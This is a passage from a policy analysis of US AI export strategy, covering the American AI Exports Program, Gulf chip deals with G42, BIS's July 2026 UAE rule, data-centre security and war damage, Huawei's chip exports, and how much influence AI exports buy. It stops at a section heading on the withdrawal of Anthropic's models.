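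The objection fits what is known about the first 33 packages. Microsoft and IBM have sold technology to foreign governments for decades and have their own sales staff in most large markets. If the British tax authority had signed with Salesforce in December instead of October, Commerce could have presented the contract as an early success for the programme, even though the customer, product and price might have been the same.

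In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited government advocacy with more than $383 billion in deals since 20 January 2025, compared with $73.4 billion in the same period of the Biden administration. These figures give the value of deals that American companies won with official support, but they don't show how many the companies would have lost without it. The fivefold rise could reflect more effective advocacy, but it could also come from a few very large contracts or from officials backing more deals that were already likely to succeed.

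The administration justifies the programme by citing the wider benefits of exporting. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce who heads ITA, said it would support well-paid American jobs and help to build the world's AI infrastructure on American technology, standards and values. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the call for proposals, Kimmitt argued that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies. These are reasons to want exports, but someone who accepts them all could still doubt that Microsoft needs the government's help to export.

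Kratsios and Ball gave a better answer by pointing to buyers the market serves badly, such as governments that want small data centres for sensitive services. Finance could determine whether these sales happen. Additionality is therefore likely to be highest in what some analysts call swing markets, countries that could adopt either American or Chinese AI and where private companies may invest too little on their own. Sales of ordinary cloud software by an established company to a rich country are likely to have the lowest additionality.

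Commerce has partly built this idea into its rules. According to the call for proposals, an application is stronger if the market has proven demand and American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, such as China. This is only a preference, and Commerce can designate a package for any market if it considers doing so to be in the national interest.

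The two parts of the preference can also conflict. Proven demand makes a sale more likely, but a company may well pursue such a market without help. A Chinese competitor is a better sign that help might matter, though an American company may still be the favourite. To judge this, officials would need to know how close the buyer was to a decision and what the competing offer contained.

Commerce could collect that information with its existing powers. For each on-demand bid, it could record the state of the negotiations and the competing offers before officials intervene, then publish what help the consortium received. The companies behind the 45 applications not in the first group might also provide a comparison. If their foreign sales grew as fast as those of the designated companies over the next two years, the programme would probably have added little. The comparison would be imperfect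 because Commerce presumably chose the stronger proposals and may yet approve some of the others.

The call for proposals does not require designated consortia to report their sales, so Commerce would have to ask for this information separately. Lending has more of a safeguard, because the Export-Import Bank's charter instructs it to supplement private capital and not compete with it. In principle, this should steer the bank's loans towards projects that commercial banks would not finance on similar terms.

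Judging the program only by the number or value of the extra contracts it produces could also miss other benefits. A contract that would have been signed anyway might go ahead sooner because BIS reviewed the licence faster. It might also include better security, since consortia have to describe their safeguards and the standards behind them.

### The programme compared with the Gulf model

The U.S. Department of Commerce kept using the Gulf model after the programme opened. It announced its chip deal with Qatar a week after the first 33 designations, so by late November 2026 it was using two quite different methods of exporting AI.

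| | American AI Exports Program | Gulf model |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the deal | American companies propose a package; a foreign buyer may come later | Two governments negotiate, alongside companies that already have projects |
| Who pays | The buyer, possibly with American loans, guarantees or insurance | The partner country and the companies involved; the partner also promises to invest in the United States |
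| What is traded | The buyer pays for technology; Washington helps the seller | Washington gives access to chips in return for investment and security commitments |
| Who checks | Commerce and other departments before designation; BIS where a licence applies; lenders where there is a loan | BIS and the partner government, under licence conditions and security agreements |

If a Gulf data centre loses money, its owners and investors there bear most of the loss. If a poorer country defaults on an American loan for a data centre, the US government bears some or all of the loss. Washington may consider that a reasonable price for keeping a Chinese supplier out, but it would be paying for influence itself rather than asking the partner to pay for access, as it did in the Gulf.

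Washington also has less leverage over a ministry that buys a designated package than over a Gulf government, which risks losing access to the next generation of chips if it breaks its promises. Buying a package obligates the ministry to the seller under the contract, but does not by itself commit it to anything with Washington. By the time the ministry signs, American officials have already provided their introductions and advocacy and cannot withdraw them.

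Oversight is similarly uneven. Before designation, officials review who owns the companies and how they would protect the system. The call for proposals does not give ITA a continuing role in monitoring how customers use what they buy. BIS can attach conditions to licensed chips, and a federal lender can write conditions into a loan. If a company sells software with neither a licence nor a loan, most of the monitoring would be left to that company, which may be reluctant to report a problem because it wants to keep the customer.

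## What makes a buyer trusted: security conditions and approved companies

Before BIS approves a sale of advanced chips to the Gulf, it has to decide whether to trust the buyer. Officials in both countries speak of trusted partners, but the phrase can refer to three different things:

- a friendly government, which shares enough of Washington's aims to help enforce its rules
- a reliable company, which keeps its promises about whom it deals with and how it uses the chips
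- a secure site, where it is hard to steal chips or models and where staff would notice misuse.

A buyer can have good security, an honest record or a trusted government without having the other two. A well-guarded data centre can belong to a company with hidden Chinese partners, an honest company can have careless guards, and even a company with a perfect record has to obey its own government.

### Risks and safeguards

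The risks also differ. Diversion requires moving the chips, but remote access lets someone in another country, such as a supplier to the Chinese military, use them where they are. An approved customer could misuse the chips for harmful work such as surveillance or weapons research, and a thief could copy the weights of an American model running at the site. Sacks's argument that AI servers are too bulky to smuggle like diamonds applies only to diversion.

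G42 has described its safeguards in more detail than Humain, though it has an obvious interest in making them sound strong. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) covered them while the company was waiting for its export approval. In February 2026 G42 announced plans to extend them. The main types are:

- **Physical security**, against theft and tampering. G42 locks down its data centres and equips them only with Western hardware, to avoid hidden Chinese access. It also keeps the computing machines physically separate from cameras and cooling systems, so that a hacker who breaks into a camera cannot reach the servers through it.
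- **Checks on people**, against dishonest staff and disguised customers. G42 screens workers, visitors and customers, and does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites. A customer check is only as good as the ownership records behind it, because a Chinese company can rent computing power through a firm registered elsewhere.
- **Limits on remote access**, against use by Chinese companies that could not buy the chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models or doing military and intelligence work, but not from using ordinary cloud services, since it helps Washington if they depend on foreign suppliers. The BIS rule of November 2026 now restricts such access in many countries.
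- **Monitoring and reporting**, against diversion and misuse. G42 records activity in its data centres and looks for unusual changes in computing, which might mean that a customer is training a very large model. It plans to add checks on each chip's location and cryptographic tracking of how customers use the chips.
- **Inspection**, against false reports. The UAE has agreed to regular audits, and BIS has an export control officer in the country.

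Monitoring can show that someone is training a large model, but it is much harder to tell from computing activity alone whether the model is for designing medicines or missiles, so officials would still need to know who the customer is and what it does.

G42 says it developed its secure system, the Regulated Technology Environment, under the guidance of both governments. The controls are "aligned with" principles from a US government security standard, which is a weaker claim than independent certification. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the tracking plan could be "unprecedented", according to circuit.news' *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* objects that G42 would be writing standards to suit its own future purchases. The report is partisan, but this objection has some force.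 G42 promised regulators "structured engagement channels", which may or may not include direct access to the tracking data. Without that access, BIS would rely on G42 to report its own violations.

### G42's Chinese holdings

G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei. After the New York Times reported on those ties in November 2023, G42 said it was cutting off its Chinese suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," said its chief executive, Peng Xiao (Fortune, 2024). In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House committee on China, urged the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42. A month later he welcomed G42's sale of its stakes in Chinese companies (Export Compliance Daily, *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, 2024).

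In July 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over the management of G42's China fund, 42XFund, which held stakes in units of the retailer JD.com and of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Royal Group is G42's parent company and the majority owner of the conglomerate to which Lunate belongs. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, oversees all of these companies. Bloomberg's sources questioned whether the transfer fitted the spirit of a secret agreement in which G42 had promised the Biden administration that it would turn away from China. It was unclear exactly what G42 had promised to do with the assets, so the transfer may have complied with the agreement.

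The transfer of the ByteDance shares shows the limits of a condition that applies to only one company. G42 can truthfully say that it has no Chinese investments while other businesses of its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, have them. Owning ByteDance shares does not by itself give a Chinese company access to chips in Abu Dhabi. A stricter condition would cover every company under the same owner, but Abu Dhabi would probably resist it because Sheikh Tahnoon also controls some of its largest sovereign funds.

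G42 seems to have made a cleaner break with Chinese equipment. In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, defended Microsoft's investment in G42, saying it had pushed out Huawei. Removing Huawei's equipment directly reduces the risk of spying or sabotage at a data centre, whoever owns the shares in ByteDance.

A more serious allegation came in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 suggesting that G42 had given Huawei technology that the Chinese military then used to improve its air-to-air missiles. The report relied on two sources, according to Middle East Eye. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, noted in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) that the claim was unconfirmed but urged the administration to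 consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 25 days after the Financial Times article.

The alleged transfer happened before G42 promised to leave China, so it is not evidence that the company broke that promise. But G42 still has the same chairman, and if the claim is true, the company once transferred the kind of military technology that American controls exist to protect. A few years of clean inspections would be better evidence that the company has changed than the sale of some shares.

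There are also doubts about the UAE government. Middle East Eye reported in November 2025 on an American intelligence assessment that the UAE had hosted Chinese military personnel at a base. A former senior official told the outlet, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US." That is one anonymous opinion, given before the UAE sided with Washington in the 2026 war with Iran.

### What a good deal would require

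Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set out their conditions in May 2025, when the terms of the deals were still open. A company receiving large quantities of chips would have to cut its financial and ownership links to China and Russia and remove their technology. It would need American permission before passing chips on, and would have to report regularly on where the chips were and how it protected them. The host government would back these promises with legal guarantees.

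They also wanted to limit Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, which Lawfare considered one of the main concessions to seek. In 2024 the venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi oil company, joined a $400 million funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer. A country could therefore keep its American chips secure and still pay for the development of Chinese alternatives. Lawfare also suggested that Gulf governments replace Chinese cloud services with American ones. At the time, the UAE's TAMM platform for government services ran on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform.

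Limiting the number of chips is a separate safeguard. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that tens of thousands over two to three years would be a manageable risk, although even that many could support nuclear weapons modelling. If Gulf companies received the equivalent of more than roughly 400,000 H100s in two years, they would be on course to build data centres on the scale of the world's largest. These thresholds would be higher today because the largest sites have grown, but the reasoning still applies, since a security failure does less harm at a small site. G42's November 2025 approval, for up to 35,000 chips, was within the range they considered manageable.

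Supporters of the deals can reply that the risk is low even with imperfect conditions, because American companies run many of the sites and the buyers fear losing their supply. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy partly agree. They say officials should worry less about diversion when an American company is ultimately responsible for the chips, because Washington has more ways to punish a violation. But they add that misuse remains a problem, because cloud companies often know little about what their customers do.

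The argument about supply is persuasive for G42. A company planning several gigawatts of computing would lose far more from an American cut-off than it could earn by selling chips to China. Lawfare pointed out in 2025 that no other country could supply as many high-end chips. But the threat of a cut-off does little to deter a dishonest employee or a customer hiding its identity, who may not care whether G42 gets its next shipment. The threat also depends on Washington discovering the violation and being willing to act, and a cut-off would also hurt Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, which all had large projects in the UAE by late 2026.

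### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring individual chip licences for the UAE's main buyers and put them on an approved list. The changes are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. American export rules sort countries into lettered groups, with tighter restrictions for the D groups and better access for A:5. BIS made four changes:

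1. **It removed the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4**, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles. This opened up several licence exceptions. Until then, for example, an American company could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a missile-controlled drone at an Emirati trade show.
2. **It added the UAE to Group A:5.** Members can receive many sensitive goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers some military items, satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. In the UAE, only recipients on the approved list can use it.
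3. **It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips.** At the time, BIS enforced that requirement only for certain country groups, and D:4 was the reason it applied to the UAE. Leaving D:4 would have freed every buyer in the country, so BIS kept the UAE under the requirement by name.
4. **It exempted approved buyers from that requirement.** An exporter can ship chips without a licence if the recipient and every end user are on the list.

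| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips | Strategic Trade Authorization | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed | Yes | None |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed unless BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them for this purpose | Not applicable |

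BIS also said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company that is not on the list. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its risks to national security (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)).

A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The criteria include the company's compliance record. The procedure does not mention the Defense Department, where some officials doubted in 2024 that G42 would fully separate from China.

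Separate rules on dangerous uses and users still apply to approved companies. The law firm Morgan Lewis warned exporters in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that they could be liable if they knew a violation was highly probable. An American company therefore has to investigate signs of diversion even when its customer is on the list.

BIS's reasons were mostly about the UAE government. The UAE became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in September 2024 and, according to BIS, played a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. BIS also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and praised the UAE's export control system and cooperation with American officials. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance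 in Washington's Iran strategy.

BIS published no assessment of how G42 had met the security conditions of its November 2025 approval, and there was little to assess so soon after the first delivery. The evidence for trusting the UAE as an ally was therefore stronger than the evidence for trusting G42 with a large number of chips.

The list also approves whole companies, whereas the advance vetting that BIS introduced in 2024 covers individual data centres. The July rule leaves G42's address blank, and even a listed address would only help exporters identify the company. G42 could presumably install chips in a new building without a fresh review, the kind of drift Chavez warned about.

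### Becoming an American company

Unlike the other approved buyers, G42 and Core42 will have to apply again to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, according to BIS.

Law firms have given different dates for the deadline. Steptoe gives 6 April 2027, which matches the rule. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives 10 April. Morgan Lewis wrote that approval would expire 270 days after 6 April 2027, but added in brackets that this meant 270 days after the rule took effect, which is 6 April itself.

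BIS's explanation implies that the companies can keep their approval by becoming American, but the legal text does not mention nationality and ends the approval automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice. Even if G42 became American in time, it would be safer with written confirmation from BIS.

The rule does not define a "U.S. company", as Morgan Lewis pointed out. There are at least three possibilities:

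- G42 could register a parent company in an American state, which would be quick but might change very little.
- It could move its headquarters, since BIS describes the other approved companies as "U.S.-headquartered".
- It could sell a majority of its shares to Americans.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A minority sale would leave Sheikh Tahnoon's group in control. It would also fall short of the 51 per cent American ownership that the American AI Exports Program requires for models, though BIS does not have to use the same test.

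A real change of nationality would help Washington somewhat, because American courts could more easily punish the parent company or demand its records. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested something similar in 2025, proposing that the largest shipments go to joint ventures with American companies or to those companies' subsidiaries. But the data centres and most of their staff would still be in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law.

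Making G42 an American company would also be awkward for the UAE. According to Semafor, G42 began building its secure systems partly in response to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that can force American technology companies to hand over customer data stored abroad. Emirati officials saw the law as a threat to their control over their own data. The law could then apply to G42, and some of the government customers it was created to serve might object.

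### Whether BIS can check

BIS expects the July rule to cut licence applications by about 50 a year, saving applicants only 25 hours of paperwork. The main benefit for buyers is therefore avoiding delays and conditions. Each application let BIS examine a buyer and set terms before the chips left the United States. With approved companies, it has to rely more on checks after delivery.

Those checks were already weak. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) described BIS as "chronically understaffed and underfunded" and said it mostly investigated violations after they had happened. It recommended placing intelligence specialists alongside BIS's lawyers and engineers to find shell companies and smuggling routes earlier. This would help identify disguised customers, whom a visit to a data centre is unlikely to uncover.

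It is also unclear which conditions G42 now has to meet. The U.S. Department of Commerce has not published the requirements for its November 2025 approval, and the July rule does not repeat them or specify whether they cover chips that G42 buys without a licence. Morgan Lewis expects the compliance systems that Emirati companies built for earlier approvals to shape what Washington asks of others, but such expectations are harder to enforce than licence conditions. The April 2027 deadline gives G42 a good reason to keep reporting until then.

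The July rule applies only to the UAE, so the Saudi company Humain still needs BIS's permission for its chips, and BIS can still attach conditions. This makes Humain easier to supervise than G42, even though Saudi Arabia has promised less in public about security.

### Data centres as military targets

None of these safeguards could stop Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported direct hits on the two sites in the UAE. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the damage there and in Bahrain disrupted banks, payment systems and ride-hailing apps for more than 24 hours.

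Cloud companies prepare for a fire or power cut by dividing each region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. The strikes put two of Amazon's three UAE zones out of action at the same time (TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Standard backup plans failed because they covered the loss of only one zone. Amazon advised customers to restore their systems from distant backups and move their work out of the Middle East. At the end of April, it still expected repairs in the UAE to take several months (Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*).

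Atalan recounted in *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency* that another strike damaged Amazon's operation in Bahrain in April, and that debris from an interception hit an Oracle building in Dubai. Some Gulf customers began asking Indian companies for space, with enquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks. Atalan expected delays and more backup sites abroad, but not a general retreat from the Gulf.

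Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, was more optimistic. By 6 May Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles and 253 drones got through. Soliman concluded from this interception rate of about 95 per cent that the Gulf states could defend their data centres. The rate is high, but it is an average for the whole Gulf, and direct hits on two sites were enough to cripple most of a cloud region. An attacker can also concentrate its fire on one large campus whose location is well known.

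Soliman proposed spreading computing over several sites and possibly giving the largest ones their own air defences. The UAE is reportedly considering both. Spreading the chips out would limit the damage from any one attack but make the other kinds of security harder, because each site would need its own guards, more staff would have access, and BIS would have more places to inspect.

Backup sites raise a licensing problem too. Atalan suggested that Gulf states keep spare capacity for one another. G42's approval covers deliveries within the UAE, so moving its chips to Saudi Arabia in an emergency could require separate permission. Moving only the data and software would be easier, but then someone has to pay for chips in the second country that sit idle most of the time.

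The war also showed that a close relationship with Washington can make a site less safe. Joseph Farsakh argued in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* that Iran attacked the UAE more fiercely than neighbours that had kept more distance from the United States and Israel. He wrote that the Amazon systems serving Gulf banks were also processing targeting data for American forces. Iran published a list of 29 technology sites in the region it considered legitimate targets. In April, it threatened to strike Stargate UAE if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal. G42 could not have reduced that risk by following American security rules more carefully.

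### If the government changes its policy

Suppose a Gulf company with 200,000 advanced chips meets every condition for three years. Its reports are accurate, its sites pass inspection and it has no Chinese customers. Then its government decides, perhaps after another war, to become neutral between Washington and Beijing. It ends American inspections and orders the company to rent computing power to a Chinese state laboratory.

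The company is no longer a safe buyer once its government has changed. It is as competent and honest as before, but it cannot easily refuse a government order. Guards and cameras do not help, because the people in charge of them would follow the same order.

BIS could quickly take the company off the approved list, since the July rule needed no public consultation and took effect the day BIS released it. New chips would stop arriving, and American companies could withdraw their staff, models and software support. But the installed chips would keep working, and a Chinese laboratory could do a great deal with 200,000 of them in the time they had left. If the company had bought them evenly over the three years and each lasted four years, that would be two and a half years on average.

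A dramatic break of this kind seems unlikely in the UAE at present. Its ambassador says the country is committed to American technology, and Farsakh expects the war to push Gulf governments towards more independence without turning their technology investment away from the United States. A partial change, such as shorter inspections or a refusal to identify certain customers, is easier to imagine. It would also be harder to respond to, because each step might seem too minor to justify cutting off an ally.

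Some safeguards work better than others in this situation. Dividing chips among several owners would help because, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted, a government would struggle to seize separate data centres and combine them. Approving chips in stages would limit how many are in the country when its policy changes. Approvals that expire would also limit the number, since Washington could review the relationship at each renewal without accusing anyone of a violation.

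Under the July rule, only the approvals of G42 and Core42 expire. The approval of Emirati government agencies has no expiry date, although they would be the first to carry out a change of policy. The rule also does not limit how many chips approved buyers can receive, whereas G42's approval eight months earlier was capped at 35,000.

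## Whether selling the stack brings lasting influence

The Trump administration accepts the security risks of selling AI to the Gulf partly because it expects lasting influence in return. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the fullest case for that expectation in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. It argues that the country whose technology attracts the most developers and software will win the AI race. It gives semiconductors as the example to follow, since American demand was only 19.2 per cent of the world total in 2024 but American companies had 50.4 per cent of the market.

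The strategic argument has four premises:

1. Other countries will build their AI on someone's technology.
2. China can supply an alternative if the United States does not.
3. Early adoption is hard to reverse.
4. Dependence gives the supplier influence.

A supplier can succeed in one sense and fail in another, so four terms need defining:

- **Market share** is a supplier's portion of all sales or use.
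- **Dependence** is what a buyer would lose if supply stopped, and how long it would take to find a replacement.
- **Influence** is the ability to change the buyer's decisions on other matters, such as whose telecoms equipment it installs.
- **Control** is the ability to decide directly what a system does, or to switch it off.

A Chinese developer whose open-weight model runs in thousands of Brazilian offices has market share but almost no control, because it cannot recall files the offices have downloaded. OpenAI, by contrast, would control its models at Stargate UAE even if few Emiratis used them.

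### What countries build on

Even governments that want their own AI usually start from foreign technology. In the Lawfare essay *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2 Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Rio de Janeiro's city government has also published a model based on Qwen.

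The first premise is therefore sound, but the argument also depends on each country building mainly on one supplier's technology, which buyers avoid where they can. In CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project, a research agency, said that companies generally prefer to diversify their suppliers.

Chinese technology companies have made dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, according to a database of Chinese activity in the region that Lee described in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026). Huawei agreed to develop Arabic-language AI for Saudi Arabia in 2020, and Alibaba's cloud division works on smart cities there. The largest contract with a published value was a $206 million joint venture in 2022, far smaller than the American data centre deals. Lee concluded that China's technology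 ties in the region were broader than they were deep. Chinese suppliers have nevertheless continued to do business in both countries, so an American sale does not by itself shut them out.

### Huawei's chip exports

Huawei is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export a Chinese technology stack, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). By August 2026 it had spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad without completing a deal, Stan reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026). The deployment of 3,000 chips announced in Malaysia in 2025 evidently never became a confirmed export.

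The most serious attempt so far was in Egypt, where Huawei bid to build government data centres within 12 months, using 1,408 chips to train models and 600 to run finished ones. Together, the chips would have had roughly the power of a few hundred of Nvidia's best. The US State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, arrived in Cairo on 1 September.

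A week after Xi's arrival, three companies signed agreements for a $1 billion AI data centre in Egypt with Nvidia technology. Lee gives its capacity as 200 megawatts, but Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, reports only 20 megawatts at first. None of the three is American. Cassava Technologies, an African company, will run the site, Vodafone will provide cloud services, and Egypt's Elsewedy Electric will handle construction and power. An American company still gets the chip sale, but Washington will have less control over the site than if Microsoft ran it. Egypt may not have turned Huawei away either, since nine days later The Straits Times still listed the country among the markets Huawei was exploring.

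Other buyers are at an earlier stage. Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a $494 million project to give it more control over national data (Bloomberg, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). Washington had warned against using those chips (Stan, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, 2026). The head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business told Patrick that the company was studying whether to use Ascend chips there, but gave no date (*Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026).

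Huawei's main problem is production. The Chinese developer DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times the number in the Egyptian bid. Huawei recently raised the price of that chip by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components. Its chip revenue is still expected to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 (China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026)).

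A government that wants a very large data centre in 2026 has few alternatives to American chips. It may have more when those chips wear out, because Huawei plans new chip generations for 2027 and 2028, each with twice the computing power of the last.

### Chinese models and the OpenRouter figure

China's offer is much stronger in models, and American policy is partly responsible. CNN reported that chip controls, along with smaller capital markets, pushed Chinese developers towards open models as a way to compete. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that chip controls rest on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI. That may be too strong, since leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips.

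The best-known statistic on the spread of Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of this traffic in late 2024 to "roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models" in 2026.

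The two percentages measure different things. The earlier one comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, the study found that Chinese open models had 1.2 per cent of all usage in late 2024, averaged 13 per cent in 2025 and approached 30 per cent at their peak. The 61 per cent covers only the most popular models and appears to come from OpenRouter's public ranking, which changes constantly and leaves out hundreds of others.

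The Chinese share depends heavily on which models are counted. An undated OpenRouter ranking, from August 2026 or later, had an OpenAI model in first place but seven Chinese models in the top ten. Those seven accounted for 61.1 trillion of the top ten's 84.3 trillion tokens, or 72 per cent. Broader counts give lower shares. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found 52 per cent in April among nine large vendors, and CNN reported just over 54 per cent in September. "About half" is a safer summary than 61 per cent.

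OpenRouter also handles only a small share of the world's AI use. According to a16z's *State of AI*, it processed a little over 1 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, while OpenAI's own service for developers processed about 8.6 trillion. Many of OpenRouter's users are American, too. Chris Clark, its chief operating officer, told Dataconomy that Chinese models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". OpenRouter's figures are therefore poor evidence of what ministries in Africa or South-East Asia are choosing.

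Token counts also exaggerate China's commercial success, because CodeSOTA notes that tokens from premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times more. If Chinese models had 54 per cent of the tokens and all other tokens cost ten times as much, Chinese developers would receive only about 11 per cent of the revenue. Olander expects a similar split across the whole market, with the United States keeping the profits and China gaining the users.

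In one respect OpenRouter understates Chinese use, because it cannot count models that people download and run on their own machines or models that come with a device. The America First Policy Institute reports that Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, made DeepSeek and Alibaba models the default on its phones in 2025, so over 40 per cent of African smartphone users now have a Chinese model as their default. The share who use those models is probably lower.

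### How hard it is to switch

The institute bases its case for lock-in on software. Developers prefer Nvidia's chips partly because they know CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and because PyTorch, the most popular library for building AI models, works on top of it. The institute compares this with the contest between two mobile phone standards, the European GSM and the American CDMA. CDMA was technically better, but GSM won because more companies adopted it, and by 2014 GSM had over 90 per cent of the market.

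The comparison fits some layers of the stack better than others. A phone has to use the same standard as its network, but hospitals can use different AI models.

| Layer | What ties the buyer to a supplier | How hard it is to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Software written for CUDA, and engineers who know it | Hard for training, easier for running finished models; replacement every few years gives the buyer a chance to change |
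| Cloud | Stored data, security settings and programs that rely on the provider's tools | Usually slow and expensive, but possible with a strong reason |
| Models | Instructions and tests designed for one model | Easy through a standard connection, harder after a buyer has adapted a model to its own data |
| Applications | Records, staff habits and long contracts | Probably hardest for a large public body |

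Chinese developers show that a partial move away from Nvidia is possible. According to The Straits Times, they still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run the finished models. A ministry that only needs to run a model could probably switch more easily than a company that trains its own.

Besides removing its Huawei equipment, G42 agreed in 2024 to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud and to move key parts of its infrastructure there, as Chavez describes. Its dependence on Chinese suppliers did not stop it from leaving them when Washington gave it a strong enough reason. Most governments lack G42's wealth and would find such a move harder, but American suppliers cannot assume that their own customers will never leave.

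Customers can change models much faster. Developers using OpenRouter can switch without rewriting their applications, and DeepSeek is especially easy to adopt because it works with programs designed for OpenAI's service (Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth*). The Chinese share rose from under 15 per cent to over half in about a year, which is evidence of weak lock-in, and customers could abandon Chinese models just as quickly. This weakens export supporters' claim that early adoption is hard to reverse, although they often cite the same rise to show the danger of losing the market.

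Applications are more likely to lock in a buyer. Once the British tax authority has combined its old systems on Salesforce's platform, replacing Salesforce would be a large project.

Lock-in at one layer of the stack also does not guarantee lock-in at another. Nvidia's chips can run both American models and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, so a country can depend on CUDA for years without ever becoming an OpenAI customer.

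### When dependence becomes influence

The clearest recent case of a supplier using such dependence worked against Washington. On 29 September 2025 the Trump administration extended its export controls to foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Ten days later Beijing threatened to control products anywhere in the world that contained Chinese rare earths, metals used in chips, magnets and other equipment. Washington then suspended its new rule for a year. The America First Policy Institute cites this episode as a warning about American weakness, but the episode also supports the fourth premise, since China used its position as a supplier to change a decision on another matter.

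Beijing's threat worked because nobody could quickly replace China's rare earth industry. But using influence this way can reduce it later, because the threat also gave China's customers a reason to look elsewhere. Two months later, the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to build AI supply chains with trusted countries.

In the Gulf, Washington won its main concessions before the chips arrived. After delivery, its influence depends mostly on what the partner still wants, including replacement chips, newer models and military protection. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for a partner that plans to keep growing. A small country that buys one data centre and runs downloaded models has much less to lose.

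### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

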